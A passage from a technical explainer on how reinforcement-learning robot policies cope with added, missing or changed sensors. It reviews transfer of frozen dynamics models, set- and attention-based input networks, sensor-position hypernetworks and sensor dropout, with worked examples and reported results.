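For an added input, f drops the new reading. The assumption then requires that two situations with the same distance error and closing speed have the same future, even if the battery is at 90% in one and at zero in the other. Our robot stops at zero charge, so no f satisfies the assumption. Where the assumption does hold, the new input can make a good policy easier to learn but can't raise the best possible return, because the old inputs already contained everything that mattered. The theory therefore doesn't cover sensors bought for their new information.

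In that case the frozen models can also hinder learning. P predicts that a robot with an empty battery will move, and no encoder can correct this. Only L_base can teach the encoder to represent the charge, while the other two losses keep pulling it towards the old representation. Reducing λ over time might help, but Sun and colleagues use a fixed λ for each task.

Losing the closing-speed sensor also breaks the assumption, unless the new observation includes past readings. A camera needs past images for the same reason.

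The assumption as printed is too strong when several new observations correspond to the same old one, a case Sun and colleagues explicitly allow. Suppose a robot gets a sharper camera, and f reduces each image to the old resolution. If the old model predicts a certain coarse image with probability 1, the assumption gives probability 1 to every sharp image that reduces to it, but only one of them can occur. The proof only needs the next sharp image to reduce to the right coarse one, so the assumption is easy to fix.

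Even when a suitable encoder exists, training may not find it, because the encoder starts from random weights, learns from data that an unskilled policy collects, and has to reduce three losses at once. Experiments are needed to determine whether training succeeds.

### The experiments

Sun and colleagues tested seven simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In Acrobot, a two-part pendulum has to swing up. The cheetah tasks, Hopper and Walker2d involve robots that walk or run, and in 3DBall a cube balances a ball on top.

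| Task | Old inputs | New inputs | Size of z | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | State readings | Difference of two 40 × 90 images | 16 | 18 |
| Acrobot | State readings | Difference of two 40 × 40 images | 32 | 5 |
| Cheetah-Run | State readings | 84 × 84 image | 50 | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 numbers | 145 numbers | 256 | 1 |
| Hopper | 11 numbers | 91 numbers | 256 | 1 |
| Walker2d | 17 numbers | 145 numbers | 256 | 1 |
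| 3DBall | 8 numbers, including the ball's velocity | 45 numbers: 9 past frames without velocity | 8 | 10 |

The first two tasks used DQN, an algorithm that estimates the return of each discrete action, and the others used Soft Actor-Critic. The transfer method had four competitors:

- the same algorithm learning the new task from scratch
- the same algorithm with P and R as extra prediction tasks, also learned from scratch
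- an agent that kept the old policy's later layers and trained a new encoder without the prediction losses
- an agent whose encoder first learned to match old and new observations by time

The transfer method learned faster than all four in the new tasks. In Hopper, Walker2d and 3DBall, it ended with a higher return than the old policy. If the assumption held exactly in those three tasks, the new inputs couldn't have raised the best possible return, so the old policies must have been suboptimal. The main results are learning curves without a table of final scores, so it is hard to say how large the gains were.

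The gain was small in Walker2d. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the robot's complicated dynamics, which make its next state harder to predict than HalfCheetah's. They recommend the method when P and R have low errors in the old task. Engineers can measure those errors on held-out recordings before they remove the old sensors.

In further tests on CartPole with images, using 20 seeds, learning P and R from scratch in the new task helped a little, but less than transferring them. With random frozen models, the agent didn't learn at all, which was worse than using no models. The benefit of transfer therefore came from what the models contained. The agent also failed when a single linear layer estimated returns from the encoder's output. This fits the theory, since estimating returns from a sufficient vector may require a nonlinear function. Every tested value of λ beat learning without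 transfer, and larger values generally worked better. In the continuous control tasks, transferring only P or only R also helped, but transferring both worked best.

The CartPole images also happen to test the assumption. Sun and colleagues crop them around the cart, which hides most of the information about its position on the track. That position matters because the attempt ends if the cart goes too far. An exact f therefore probably doesn't exist, but the method still worked.

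The tests with more sensors are weaker evidence of the method's practical value. In HalfCheetah, 128 inertia and velocity values from the simulator are added to the original 17 inputs. Engineers who know which 17 are the old ones could set the weights on the rest to zero and start with the old policy's full skill. Sun and colleagues discuss this technique, called network surgery, but leave it out of the comparison because it requires knowing how the inputs correspond, which a company that installs its own sensors usually knows. The image tasks are stronger evidence, because surgery has no old weights to copy into a network that takes pixels as input.

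They also suggest changing the inputs on purpose, by first training an agent on a few informative numbers from a simulator and then transferring its learned dynamics model to an agent that receives only images. This resembles distillation from a privileged teacher, except that the student is given the teacher's dynamics model and learns its own policy.

### Matching situations by time

The fourth competitor adapts an older method from Gupta, Devin and colleagues' *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They also look for an internal vector that two agents can share, but they match the agents' states by when they occur. Their agents are simulated arms with different bodies, and both have already learned a simple skill, such as reaching for a target. If both arms work at about the same speed, their states at step 20 roughly correspond.

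From such pairs, Gupta and colleagues train an encoder for each arm, f and g, together with decoders D₁ and D₂ that reconstruct the original states. The loss for one pair is

‖f(s₁) − g(s₂)‖ + ‖s₁ − D₁(f(s₁))‖ + ‖s₂ − D₂(g(s₂))‖

The first term trains the encoders to give matching states similar outputs. Encoders that always output zero would also minimize this term, but the reconstruction terms prevent that. If the arms work at different speeds, the method alternates between training the encoders and finding better pairs of states with dynamic time warping, an algorithm that stretches one sequence to fit another.

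The second arm then learns a new skill by reinforcement learning. At each step it receives a penalty proportional to its distance, in the shared space, from where the first arm was at that step. The penalty guides exploration when the task's own reward is sparse. In one task, an arm with four links had to reach through a gap and press a button, and the reward depended only on how far the button had moved. With guidance from a three-link arm, it succeeded almost every time after 7 rounds of training, compared with a success rate of 0% after 75 rounds without guidance.

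Another test more closely resembles a change of sensors. The first arm's inputs were the angles and speeds of its joints, and the second arm's were the lengths and speeds of the tendons that moved it. The second arm learned to pull a block with transfer, but without it the best success rate in 75 rounds was 4.2%. Translating one arm's states directly into the other's helped less. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a shared space can leave out whatever has no counterpart in the other arm, while a translation has to produce a complete state. But the arms also moved differently, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the inputs.

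Matching by time depends heavily on where each attempt starts. If our robot began 1.4 metres from the person in the old recording and begins 2 metres away in the new one, the first pair already treats two different distances as the same. In the method Sun and colleagues compared with their own, the agent repeated action sequences from 10% of the attempts in the old task's training, and its encoder was trained to give the same vectors at the same steps. Because the tasks usually start from random positions, the pairs didn't match. The agent did no better than learning from scratch in most tasks, and sometimes failed to learn, as in 3DBall.

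This is a good reason to be cautious about matching by time, but it does not fully test Gupta and colleagues' method, because the adapted version had no skill that both agents had already mastered and used the matched encoder only as a starting point, without the penalty that guided the arms.

### Dynamics models that accept different sensors

Later research gives only indirect evidence on Sun and colleagues' gains, because it usually changes the machine or the task along with the sensors.

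In *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single dynamics model, TrajWorld, on over 1.3 million recorded attempts from 80 simulated environments, which had between 3 and 78 sensor readings. The network treats each reading as a separate item, so it can accept any number of them. It alternately relates each reading to its own past and to the other readings at the same moment, which lets it infer from recent history how the readings affect each other. It also divides the range between each reading's lowest and highest recorded values into bins, so a switch from metres to centimetres would make no difference if engineers recomputed the range.

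In a test on pendulums with unfamiliar gravity, a version of TrajWorld trained on other pendulums had a squared error of 0.000017 without the recent history and 0.0000029 with it. Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned the large model on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, which they had kept out of its training. It predicted the robots' next readings considerably better than the same network without the earlier training. It also improved off-policy evaluation, which estimates from recorded data how well a policy would perform. This suggests that knowledge of dynamics can carry over between sets of sensors, but better prediction and evaluation don't show that a policy would learn faster.

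The best test on real machines had a less encouraging result. Bouaziz, Ostertag and Demasles (2026), in *World Models for Cross-Machine CNC Transfer under Partial Sensor Overlap*, trained a latent dynamics model on recordings from a computer-controlled machine tool with 17 sensor channels. They then applied it, without further training, to a second machine that shared only 10 of them. The encoder skips missing channels, so the same weights work on both machines. The errors on the second machine, in normalised units, were:

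| Forecasting method | Error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last reading | 0.654 |
| Latent dynamics model | 0.546 |
| PatchTST, a forecasting network | 0.503 |
| iTransformer, another forecasting network | 0.498 |
| Latent dynamics model, rescaling each stretch of data | 0.495 |

The unmodified model was barely better than always predicting the average reading, and for predictions 8 and 16 seconds ahead it was worse. Rescaling each stretch of data by its own mean and standard deviation made the model as accurate as the other networks, but far too confident when a machine started after standing still. Pretraining the model to predict internal vectors hadn't helped on the first machine either. The error there was 0.813 with pretraining and 0.811 without.

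A result from an earlier version of the model is more worrying for control. Shuffling the planned commands changed the error on the second machine by less than 0.005, so the model's predictions hardly depended on the commands. A new encoder can't learn the effects of actions from such a model. In our centimetre example, the transition error revealed the wrong scale only because P contained the effect of the motor command. Bouaziz and colleagues have not yet repeated the shuffling test on the final model. The two machines also had different dynamics, so the experiment doesn't rule out better results when only a machine's sensors change.

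Data preparation revealed three unit mismatches: watts against kilowatts, millimetres per second against millimetres per minute, and degrees per second against revolutions per minute. These are real examples of changes that keep the layout intact and raise no error.

### Dynamics models carried to other robots and tasks

A change to a robot's body is harder to handle than a change to its sensors because it also changes the transition dynamics P. *Cross-Embodiment Motion Planning by Coupling Body-Agnostic World Model with Differentiable Ego-Dynamics* (2026) points out that navigation models which predict the effects of commands learn the surroundings and the robot's dynamics together, so they need retraining for every robot.

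Several projects therefore keep a shared core and train new parts around it. *Learning a Unified Latent Space for Cross-Embodiment Robot Control* (2026) freezes the shared networks and trains only the layers that connect a new robot to them, much as Sun and colleagues train only the parts around P and R. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026) adds a small network that translates an unfamiliar robot's commands into the internal actions that the forward model already accepts. In *DexLatentWorld* (2026), a model predicted the movements of three robot hands that were absent from its training, with errors well below the 49.5 millimetres that came from predicting no motion.

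However, good predictions don't guarantee control. *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (2026) froze a policy that outputs internal actions and trained only a new decoder for an unfamiliar robot arm. The arm's correct actions could still be recovered from the internal vectors, but the policy succeeded in 0.0% of attempts on both sets of tasks, with 50 attempts per task. Small errors may have compounded from step to step, as they do in imitation learning.

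A test on physical robots was more successful, though it changed the task and kept the same sensors. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), robots reused the weights of their encoder and dynamics model for related tasks. The best model reached 90% success after 60 attempts, or 20 minutes. In a pick-and-place task, transfer gave a 53% success rate, roughly double the best result from training from scratch. Earlier training hurt agents that relied on a transferred policy without planning. These results give some support for keeping the dynamics model and replacing the policy.

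*Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which the robot's dynamics change. The agent freezes its reward model and updates its transition model at a tenth of the original learning rate. Choosing what to freeze therefore requires knowing what changed, which is difficult if two things change at once. Suppose our robot switches to centimetres while worn tyres reduce its acceleration by 20%. The transition error is now zero at k = 0.0125 instead of 0.01, so fitting the encoder to P moves it towards reading a 40-centimetre error as 50 centimetres, and only the reward error counteracts this.

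Changing sensors remain an open problem for learned models of machines in general. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of software models that track physical systems, warns that such a change can also invalidate earlier tests of the model's accuracy. The review proposes treating the inputs as a set of any size, giving each reading a description of its meaning, location or unit, and hiding some readings during training. A model could then interpret a new sensor from its description instead of learning it from scratch.

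## Training in advance for inputs that come and go

Engineers who expect a policy's sensors to change can prepare for it during the original training. They can build a network that accepts any number of inputs in any order, and they can hide inputs at random so that the policy learns to act without them. Both methods tend to reduce performance somewhat while the sensors stay the same.

### Treating the inputs as a set

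An ordinary first layer has separate weights for each slot, so swapped or missing inputs disrupt it. A set-based network passes every input through the same encoder φ, adds up the results, and gives the sum to a second network ρ:

output = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + φ(x₃))

Suppose our robot had three rangefinders that report distance errors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres. Let φ turn each reading x into the pair (x, 1). The pairs add up to (1.2, 3), and ρ divides the first number by the second to give the average, 0.4. The order of the readings doesn't affect the sum. If the third rangefinder fails, the sum is (0.7, 2) and the output is 0.35. If a fourth instead joins the original three and reads 0.4, the sum is (1.6, 4) and the output is 0.4. In a real network, training finds φ and ρ, and the sum is a longer vector, but its length never depends on the number of inputs.

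This works because all three readings mean the same thing. It fails for distance error and closing speed, which mean different things. The sum is the same for (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.4), but the original policy outputs 0.54 for the first and 0 for the second. Each value in the set therefore needs to be paired with a description of what it measures, as in ("distance error", 0.4).

*Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues, 2019) used sum pooling for a simulated car that decides when to change lanes. For every vehicle within 80 metres, the network receives the relative distance, speed and lane. The car's own speed and the available lanes are always present, so they skip the pooling step. The training data consisted of 500,000 recorded steps in which a car changed lanes at random whenever it could.

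They compared this network with three others. One had a fixed list of 20 places for vehicles and filled the empty ones with an imaginary vehicle at the edge of sensor range. One read a grid map of the road, and one was a recurrent network with attention. To test unfamiliar numbers of vehicles, they also trained all four on data with at most six vehicles in range. The scores are averages over ten training runs, on a circular road with 30 or 90 vehicles:

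| Network | 30 vehicles, trained on all traffic | 30 vehicles, trained on at most six in range | 90 vehicles, trained on all traffic | 90 vehicles, trained on at most six in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum pooling | 215.5 | 213.9 | 126.7 | 117.1 |
| Fixed list | 201.6 | 187.3 | 121.2 | 113.4 |
| Grid map | 203.2 | 179.6 | 123.9 | 106.6 |
| Recurrent | 165.0 | 150.1 | 110.0 | 103.6 |

Sum pooling scored highest in every column. With 30 vehicles on the road, restricting the training data lowered its score by less than 1%, compared with 7% for the fixed list. A likely reason is that every vehicle trains the same encoder in sum pooling, whereas each place in a fixed list has its own weights, and those for rarely occupied places get little training.

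With 90 vehicles, sum pooling lost slightly more than the fixed list, 7.6% against 6.4%. The road was a kilometre long, so about 14 of 90 evenly spread vehicles would be within range, and their sum can be larger than any sum in the restricted training data. Huegle and colleagues mention the option of taking the maximum instead, which would avoid this growth but discard the number of vehicles.

### Recognising inputs by their behaviour

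Attention is a more flexible way to combine a set. The network computes two things for each input: a key, which indicates what kind of information the input carries, and a value, which is the information itself. It compares the keys with a fixed number of queries, which don't depend on the observation. With the queries as the rows of Q, the keys as the rows of K, the values as the rows of V, and d as the length of a key, the output is

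m = σ(QKᵀ / √d) V

For three inputs and a single query q, with d = 1, this is

m = σ(qk₁)v₁ + σ(qk₂)v₂ + σ(qk₃)v₃

Let q be 1, and let σ leave numbers unchanged. If the distance error has a key of 2, the closing speed a key of 1 and the battery level a key of 0, then

m = 2 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.2) + 0 × 0.9 = 0.6

Our robot's policy applies tanh to this sum. If the battery comes first in the list, its key moves with it and the terms still add up to 0.6. If the battery sensor disappears, so does its term. σ is usually softmax, which rescales the weights to add up to 1. The order still doesn't matter, but an additional input then takes some weight away from the others.

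All of this depends on each input getting the right key. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) gave their network no labels for its inputs. Each input goes to its own copy of the same small network, which receives only that input and the agent's previous action. Each copy has to recognise its input from how the input changes over time.

Our robot's inputs would be fairly easy to tell apart. After an action of 0.54, the closing speed changes by −0.054 in a tenth of a second, the distance error by −0.02, and the battery level hardly at all. The previous action matters because several inputs can have similar ranges and patterns. Tang and Ha give the example of a walking robot, whose many joint readings look alike unless you know which motor has just moved.

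In the first test, a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, using five inputs. The scores are averages over 1,000 attempts. The ordinary network in the last two rows was trained with ten inputs, because a network trained with five could not have run for those rows.

| Inputs | Ordinary network | Attention network |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 593 | 472 |
| Shuffled | 38 | 471 |
| Every input twice | 593 | 471 |
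| Five inputs and five channels of noise | 137 | 461 |

The attention network had trained only with the five original inputs. It coped with the other tests, but in the last two Tang and Ha had to halve its internal output by hand to compensate for the doubled number of inputs. As in the driving experiment, a network that can accept more inputs doesn't automatically handle them well.

The first row shows what this flexibility costs. The attention network scored 20% less than the ordinary one because it spent the start of every attempt working out which input was which. The cost was 5% for a simulated four-legged robot with 28 inputs, and 11% in a car-racing game. When the order changed repeatedly during an attempt, the network had to start over each time:

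| Order changes | Cart and pole | Four-legged robot | Pong | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 472 | 2,576 | 21 | 801 |
| Every 500 steps | 407 | 2,548 | 18 | 805 |
| Every 100 steps | 242 | 2,406 | −10 | 768 |
| Every 25 steps | 107 | 2,053 | −20 | 732 |

For Pong and the racing game, Tang and Ha cut the screen into small patches and shuffled them. In Pong they also removed some. An agent trained with 80% of the screen missing rarely won with that much missing, but it played reasonably well when it got the whole screen, so it could use inputs that had mostly been absent in training. Patch size matters because single pixels carried too little information to work as separate inputs.

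Such a network can learn by copying an existing policy. For the four-legged robot, an attention network that copied an ordinary policy scored 2,034 with shuffled inputs, and a larger attention network scored 2,579. The ordinary policy scored 2,700 with its inputs in order and 232 with them shuffled.

The ability to work out what each input is helps when nobody has noticed a wiring mistake. In a planned upgrade, engineers usually know what each input is, so making the robot rediscover it at every start is wasteful.

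### Telling the policy where its sensors are

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* gives the policy this kind of information. The policy receives readings from sensors in a fluid, and a second network receives the positions of those sensors. The second network, a hypernetwork, outputs the weights that the policy then uses:

weights = g(sensor positions)

action = π(readings, using those weights)

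Inside g, an attention layer compares each sensor's position with the others' and averages the results. When a sensor moves, g produces slightly different weights without any retraining.

The training uses offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from recordings without acting in the environment. The recordings contain the full state of the simulated fluid, so a program can calculate what a sensor at any position would have measured, and the same recordings can be used for every sensor layout. At each training step, the program shifts every sensor by a random amount from its usual position, calculates the new readings and updates the policy.

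A critic trained on recordings may overestimate the value of actions that the recordings don't contain. The method therefore trains several critics and uses the lowest estimate. In the first of the two test systems, the critics receive the full state, so moving the sensors doesn't affect them.

That system is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a one-dimensional model of chaotic flow. The policy reads eight sensors and controls four actuators, and its reward is higher when the flow dissipates less energy and the actuators use less power. The data were 10,000 runs by a policy of medium skill. The second system is air flowing over a wing at varying speed. Six sensors measure velocity and pressure, and three jets on the upper surface are used to keep the lift steady and reduce drag. The data for this system were 2,000 runs, which already took up about 1.5 terabytes.

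With sensors that never moved, the more complicated hypernetwork performed about as well as a standard network. In the chaotic flow, three of four sensor layouts led to better policies than the one that had produced the data. The fourth did worse, probably because its sensors were farthest from the actuators.

The researchers then moved the sensors. They drew ten random layouts around each original one and tested each from 20 starting conditions. In the chaotic flow, a typical shift was about 2% of the length of the domain. Three kinds of policy had very different results:

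- The standard network, trained with fixed sensors, did worst.
- The hypernetwork, also trained with fixed sensors, lost much of its performance too.
- The hypernetwork trained with randomly moved sensors kept most of its performance, in both the chaotic flow and the flow over the wing.

The middle result shows that giving a policy the sensor positions is not enough if they never vary in training, because nothing in training then teaches g what a different position implies. The comparison slightly favours the hypernetwork. The standard network can't use positions, so the researchers rounded each new position to the nearest of 64 grid points before taking its reading.

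The study shows the returns as histograms without averages, so the size of the gains is hard to quantify. The tests also stay close to the training conditions. Training moved each sensor by up to 1/24 of the domain in either direction, and the test shifts had a standard deviation of 1/48, so about 95% of them fell within the training range.

The method also requires the number and order of the sensors to stay the same, because the policy reads its measurements from a fixed list. The study presents the method as independent of sensor order, but this is true only of g, which averages over the sensors. If two sensors swap places in the inputs to both g and the policy, g produces the same weights as before, and the policy applies them to readings in the wrong slots. An encoder that processes each reading together with its sensor's position would avoid both restrictions.

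Position-conditioned training can also adjust the sensors' usual positions in the direction that raises the expected return, because the critics estimate how good each action is. In the chaotic flow, this improved the two layouts that had room for improvement, and all four became more robust to shifts in sensor position.

### Robots that accept different cameras

Cameras are easier to describe than most sensors, because geometry determines which part of the world each pixel shows. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (Rehberg and Alexis, 2026) uses this for a drone with depth cameras, which measure the distance to whatever each pixel shows. A program uses each camera's known position, direction and lens to calculate where every measured point lies relative to the drone. It then enters the distances in a single map of all directions, 90 cells around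 by 45 cells from bottom to top. If two cameras measure the same direction, the program keeps the shorter distance.

A tree three metres straight ahead therefore appears in the same cell whichever camera sees it. This mapping is an input adapter based on geometry. But it can't fill in directions that no camera covers, so the policy receives a second map that marks each cell as measured or not. Without this second map, an unmeasured direction could look like open space.

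During reinforcement learning, the simulated drones had one to four cameras in random positions and orientations, with horizontal fields of view between 50 and 131 degrees. The reward encouraged them to fly in directions their cameras covered. The trained policy succeeded in 78% to 95% of attempts with unfamiliar layouts of up to seven cameras, and it succeeded more often when the cameras covered more directions. Rehberg and Alexis also flew a real drone through a corridor and a forest with different sets of cameras, and it kept flying when some cameras suddenly cut out.

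Ordinary colour images don't contain distances, so a program can't combine them in this way. *VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches to each image patch a description of the lines of sight along which the camera sees it. An attention network condenses the patches from all cameras into a fixed number of internal vectors. During training, the network receives images from a random subset of the cameras and has to reconstruct the views from every camera. The moving camera on the robot's wrist supplies many viewpoints without extra recordings.

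The researchers then freeze this encoder and add its output to the robot-arm model π0.5. On 16 simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 35.9% to 52.6%, but in a randomised version of the tasks it rose only from 21.6% to 23.0%. These figures mainly measure the benefit of the additional visual information. Han and colleagues also report better results than earlier models across different numbers of cameras and from unfamiliar viewpoints.

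π0.5 keeps its original camera input alongside the new one, so the policy still partly depends on a fixed view. Both this method and the drone's also need accurate camera positions. If somebody knocks a drone's camera 10 degrees out of line and nobody updates the record, a tree five metres away appears almost 0.9 metres from where it is.

### Hiding sensors during training

Even a network that accepts any set of inputs needs training on incomplete sets. Sensor dropout provides this training by multiplying each sensor's block of inputs by a mask, which is 1 if the sensor is available and 0 if the program hides it. Ordinary dropout, a common training technique, masks individual units of a network, but a real fault usually removes a whole sensor, such as a camera.

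*Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (Liu, Siravuru and colleagues, 2017) tested sensor dropout in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The car had three sources of information: its own motion and position, a laser scanner, and a camera. The program initially chose with equal probability among the 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations that include at least one source, so each source was available 4/7 of the time.

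Hiding a sensor also shrinks the total signal that reaches the next layer. To compensate, the program multiplies the remaining inputs by

α = total number of inputs / number of inputs still visible

The camera supplied 87.9% of the combined inputs, so without it the others grow by a factor of about 8.3.

The robot with two identical rangefinders, whose distance weights were 1.2 and 0.8, shows how this changes what the network learns. With sensor dropout applied to the pair, hiding either reading doubles the other. Only weights of 1 and 1 then give the correct result in all three cases:

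- both visible: 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8
- only the first visible: 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8
- only the second visible: 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8

In the racing simulator, policies trained without sensor dropout performed much worse when they lost the camera. A policy trained with dropout could still drive with both the camera and the laser scanner blocked. With mild noise on the sensors, its score fell by 9.8%, compared with 51.7% for a system that chose between three single-sensor policies. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sensor dropout.

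A car can also jerk when a sensor disappears, because the policy may steer differently with each combination of sensors. Liu and colleagues added a loss that pulls the actions for all combinations towards those of the combination the critic rates highest. With one of their two learning algorithms, the variance in steering between combinations was 0.118 without sensor dropout, 0.082 with it, and 0.014 with the additional loss. With the other, sensor dropout alone reduced the variance from 0.333 to 0.030, and the additional loss made little further difference.

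When all the sensors worked, the policies trained with sensor dropout scored slightly lower at the end of training. A later analysis in the same paper found no obvious drop in performance, so any harm from dropout was probably small in this task. The harm should be greater when a hidden sensor has no good substitute, because the network then uses part of its training to learn a different way to drive.

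### Masks, flags and hiding rates

The failure tests in the racing simulator assumed that the car could detect which sensors had failed. The program needs this information to set the mask and rescale the remaining inputs. If a camera freezes and the failure goes undetected, the mask stays at 1 and the policy keeps receiving the old image.

A missing reading that is replaced with zero can also be indistinguishable from a real one. For our robot, a distance error of zero means it is in exactly the right place. A missing-value flag removes the ambiguity. It is an extra input for each sensor that is 1 when the reading is real and 0 when it is missing. When the speed sensor fails, the observation (0.4, −0.2, 1, 1) becomes (0.4, 0, 1, 0).

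The flag also reduces the error that sensor dropout introduces. Suppose that, in training, a distance error of 0.4 usually comes with a closing speed of −0.2. The correct sum inside the tanh is then 0.6. The best distance weight is 1.5 when the speed is hidden, because 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, but it is still 2 when the speed is visible. A simple policy without a flag must use one weight for both cases, so it reacts slightly wrongly even when both sensors work. A larger network with a flag can switch between the two weights.

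*DC-Ada* (2026), a method for teams of robots with different sensors, fills the places of missing sensors with neutral constants instead of using separate flags. The constants keep extreme values out of the shared policy's inputs. The network can also infer that a sensor is absent when a block of several readings never changes. This is convenient with 16 laser readings, but a single constant could easily be a real measurement.

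How often to hide inputs depends on how many there are. If a program hides each of ten inputs independently 30% of the time, the policy gets the full set in 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8% of its training. At 5%, it gets the full set about 60% of the time but rarely practises losing several inputs together. Ten inputs have 1,023 possible combinations, so equal practice with all of them is unrealistic. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* states that many methods for missing inputs need retraining or fine-tuning for each new combination.

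Hiding inputs at random may also give the agent too little practice without the inputs whose loss does the most harm. This is one possible reason why the simulated Ant failed without its most important input, even though random inputs had been missing throughout its training. Stahlhofen and colleagues propose training against an adversary that chooses which inputs to hide, so that the agent practises under the most harmful conditions.

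The duration of outages also matters. If a program hides a camera with an independent probability of 50% at each step, the chance of ten missing images in a row is about 0.1%. At ten steps per second, the policy would almost never practise a one-second outage, but real cameras can stop working for hours. *MEMBOT* (2025), which trains a shared memory for several robot tasks with unreliable sensors, criticises earlier work for mostly ignoring outages that last several steps. Engineers can include these longer outages in training by hiding some sensors for a fraction of a second, some for several seconds and some for a whole attempt.

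### Memory and predicted readings

A policy that remembers earlier observations may be able to keep performing well through a short outage. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) tests this with a robot that defends a goal in air hockey. When puck tracking worked throughout, a policy with memory saved 99.6% of shots and one without memory saved 90.7%. When tracking failed for 400 milliseconds, they saved 96.9% and 33.3%.

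The two policies also differed in how they were trained, so the researchers tested the effect of memory alone. They erased the first policy's memory at the start of each 400-millisecond outage and changed nothing else. Its save rate fell from 96.0% to 50.2%. Operators should therefore keep the memory when readings stop, but clear it after a fault fills it with wrong values.

Planning several actions ahead may help in a similar way, since the robot can continue with a plan it made before the outage. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) tests a long-sequence version of its policy on simulated manipulation tasks and reports a 54.0% success rate on the hard tasks under normal conditions. When each attempt had a 35%, 50% or 70% chance of missing observations, the success rate was 48.4%, 46.6% and 46.2%, respectively. On the very hard tasks, it stayed between 55.0% and 56.6% across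 all three probabilities.

Another option is to fill in lost readings before they reach the policy. According to Stahlhofen and colleagues, most reinforcement learning methods for missing data do this and then train the agent on the completed observations. For short outages, a model of the dynamics can supply the values. If our robot loses both sensors just after reading (0.4, −0.2) and applies an action of 0.54, the model predicts (0.38, −0.254) a tenth of a second later. The policy chooses its next action from this prediction, and the model predicts again.

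Predictions become less accurate when each one is based on the last. If the person starts walking away at one metre per second just after the sensors fail, the estimated distance is wrong by a metre after one second. The policy should therefore receive the missing-value flag along with the estimate, and ideally the time since the last real reading. It can then learn to rely on predictions made soon after a real reading and to slow down as that reading gets older.

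### What no amount of practice can restore

Memory, prediction and sensor dropout have the same limit as an input adapter. The policy has to treat two situations the same way if its remaining inputs, past inputs and past actions are the same in both.

Suppose our robot starts up with a dead rangefinder. A person standing half a metre away and one standing two metres away both produce a closing speed of zero, so no policy can back away from the first and approach the second. With sensor dropout, the robot can still learn a sensible compromise, such as staying where it is. That is much better than reversing at nearly full power, as the original policy does when a dead rangefinder reads a gap of zero.

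A policy that fails when an input is missing may lack necessary information or may have had too little training without that input. Engineers can check by training a separate policy that never receives the input. If that policy does well, the remaining inputs are sufficient and the original policy needs more training without the missing one. If it also fails, the remaining inputs probably don't carry enough information, though the training method may also be at fault. In that case, a backup sensor is likely to help more than hiding the input more often during training.

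### Inputs of a kind that training never included

Both preparations deal with changes among familiar kinds of input. Set-based networks can accept an unfamiliar kind, but this only means that the program runs. If somebody gave a pedestrian's position and speed to the lane-changing car in the form it uses for vehicles, its encoder would treat the pedestrian as a very slow car. *Dynamic Interaction-Aware Scene Understanding for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2019) therefore gives each type of object its own encoder φₖ and adds up all the results:

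output = ρ(sum over all types k and all objects x of type k of φₖ(x))

This keeps pedestrian and car inputs separate, but a type missing from training has no trained encoder, so someone has to add and train one.

The network that recognises inputs by their behaviour has a similar problem. Tang and Ha showed that it can ignore noise and handle duplicates, but neither test required it to use new information. A battery level that slowly falls from 0.9 might get a key close to zero, in which case the robot ignores it, or it might resemble a familiar input and push the robot in some direction. Either way, the robot has not learned to return to its charger.

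Reserving an empty slot for a future sensor doesn't solve this either. If the slot always contains zero during training, its weight keeps its random starting value, because each update is proportional to the input. That random weight affects the robot's actions once someone connects the battery sensor, so engineers should set it to zero beforehand, as in network surgery.

How much descriptions of the inputs can help depends on what they contain. Positions work well because nearby positions have similar meanings, so a policy trained on many positions can handle a new one between them. For cameras, geometry also determines exactly how a view changes when the camera moves.

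Type labels are more limited. A label such as "distance" or "speed" identifies an input's kind, so the network can apply what it learned about one rangefinder to a second. A label for a new kind of input doesn't help in this way, because the network hasn't learned what it means.

A text description could connect a new kind of input to an old one. A language model represents "remaining battery charge" and "remaining fuel" by similar vectors, so a policy that has learned to refuel when its tank is low might also recharge when its battery is low. This requires training the policy with many described inputs, including some with a role similar to the new one's. Our robot has only received distance and speed. The text could identify 0.9 as a battery level, but nothing in the robot's training connects a battery level with what it should do.
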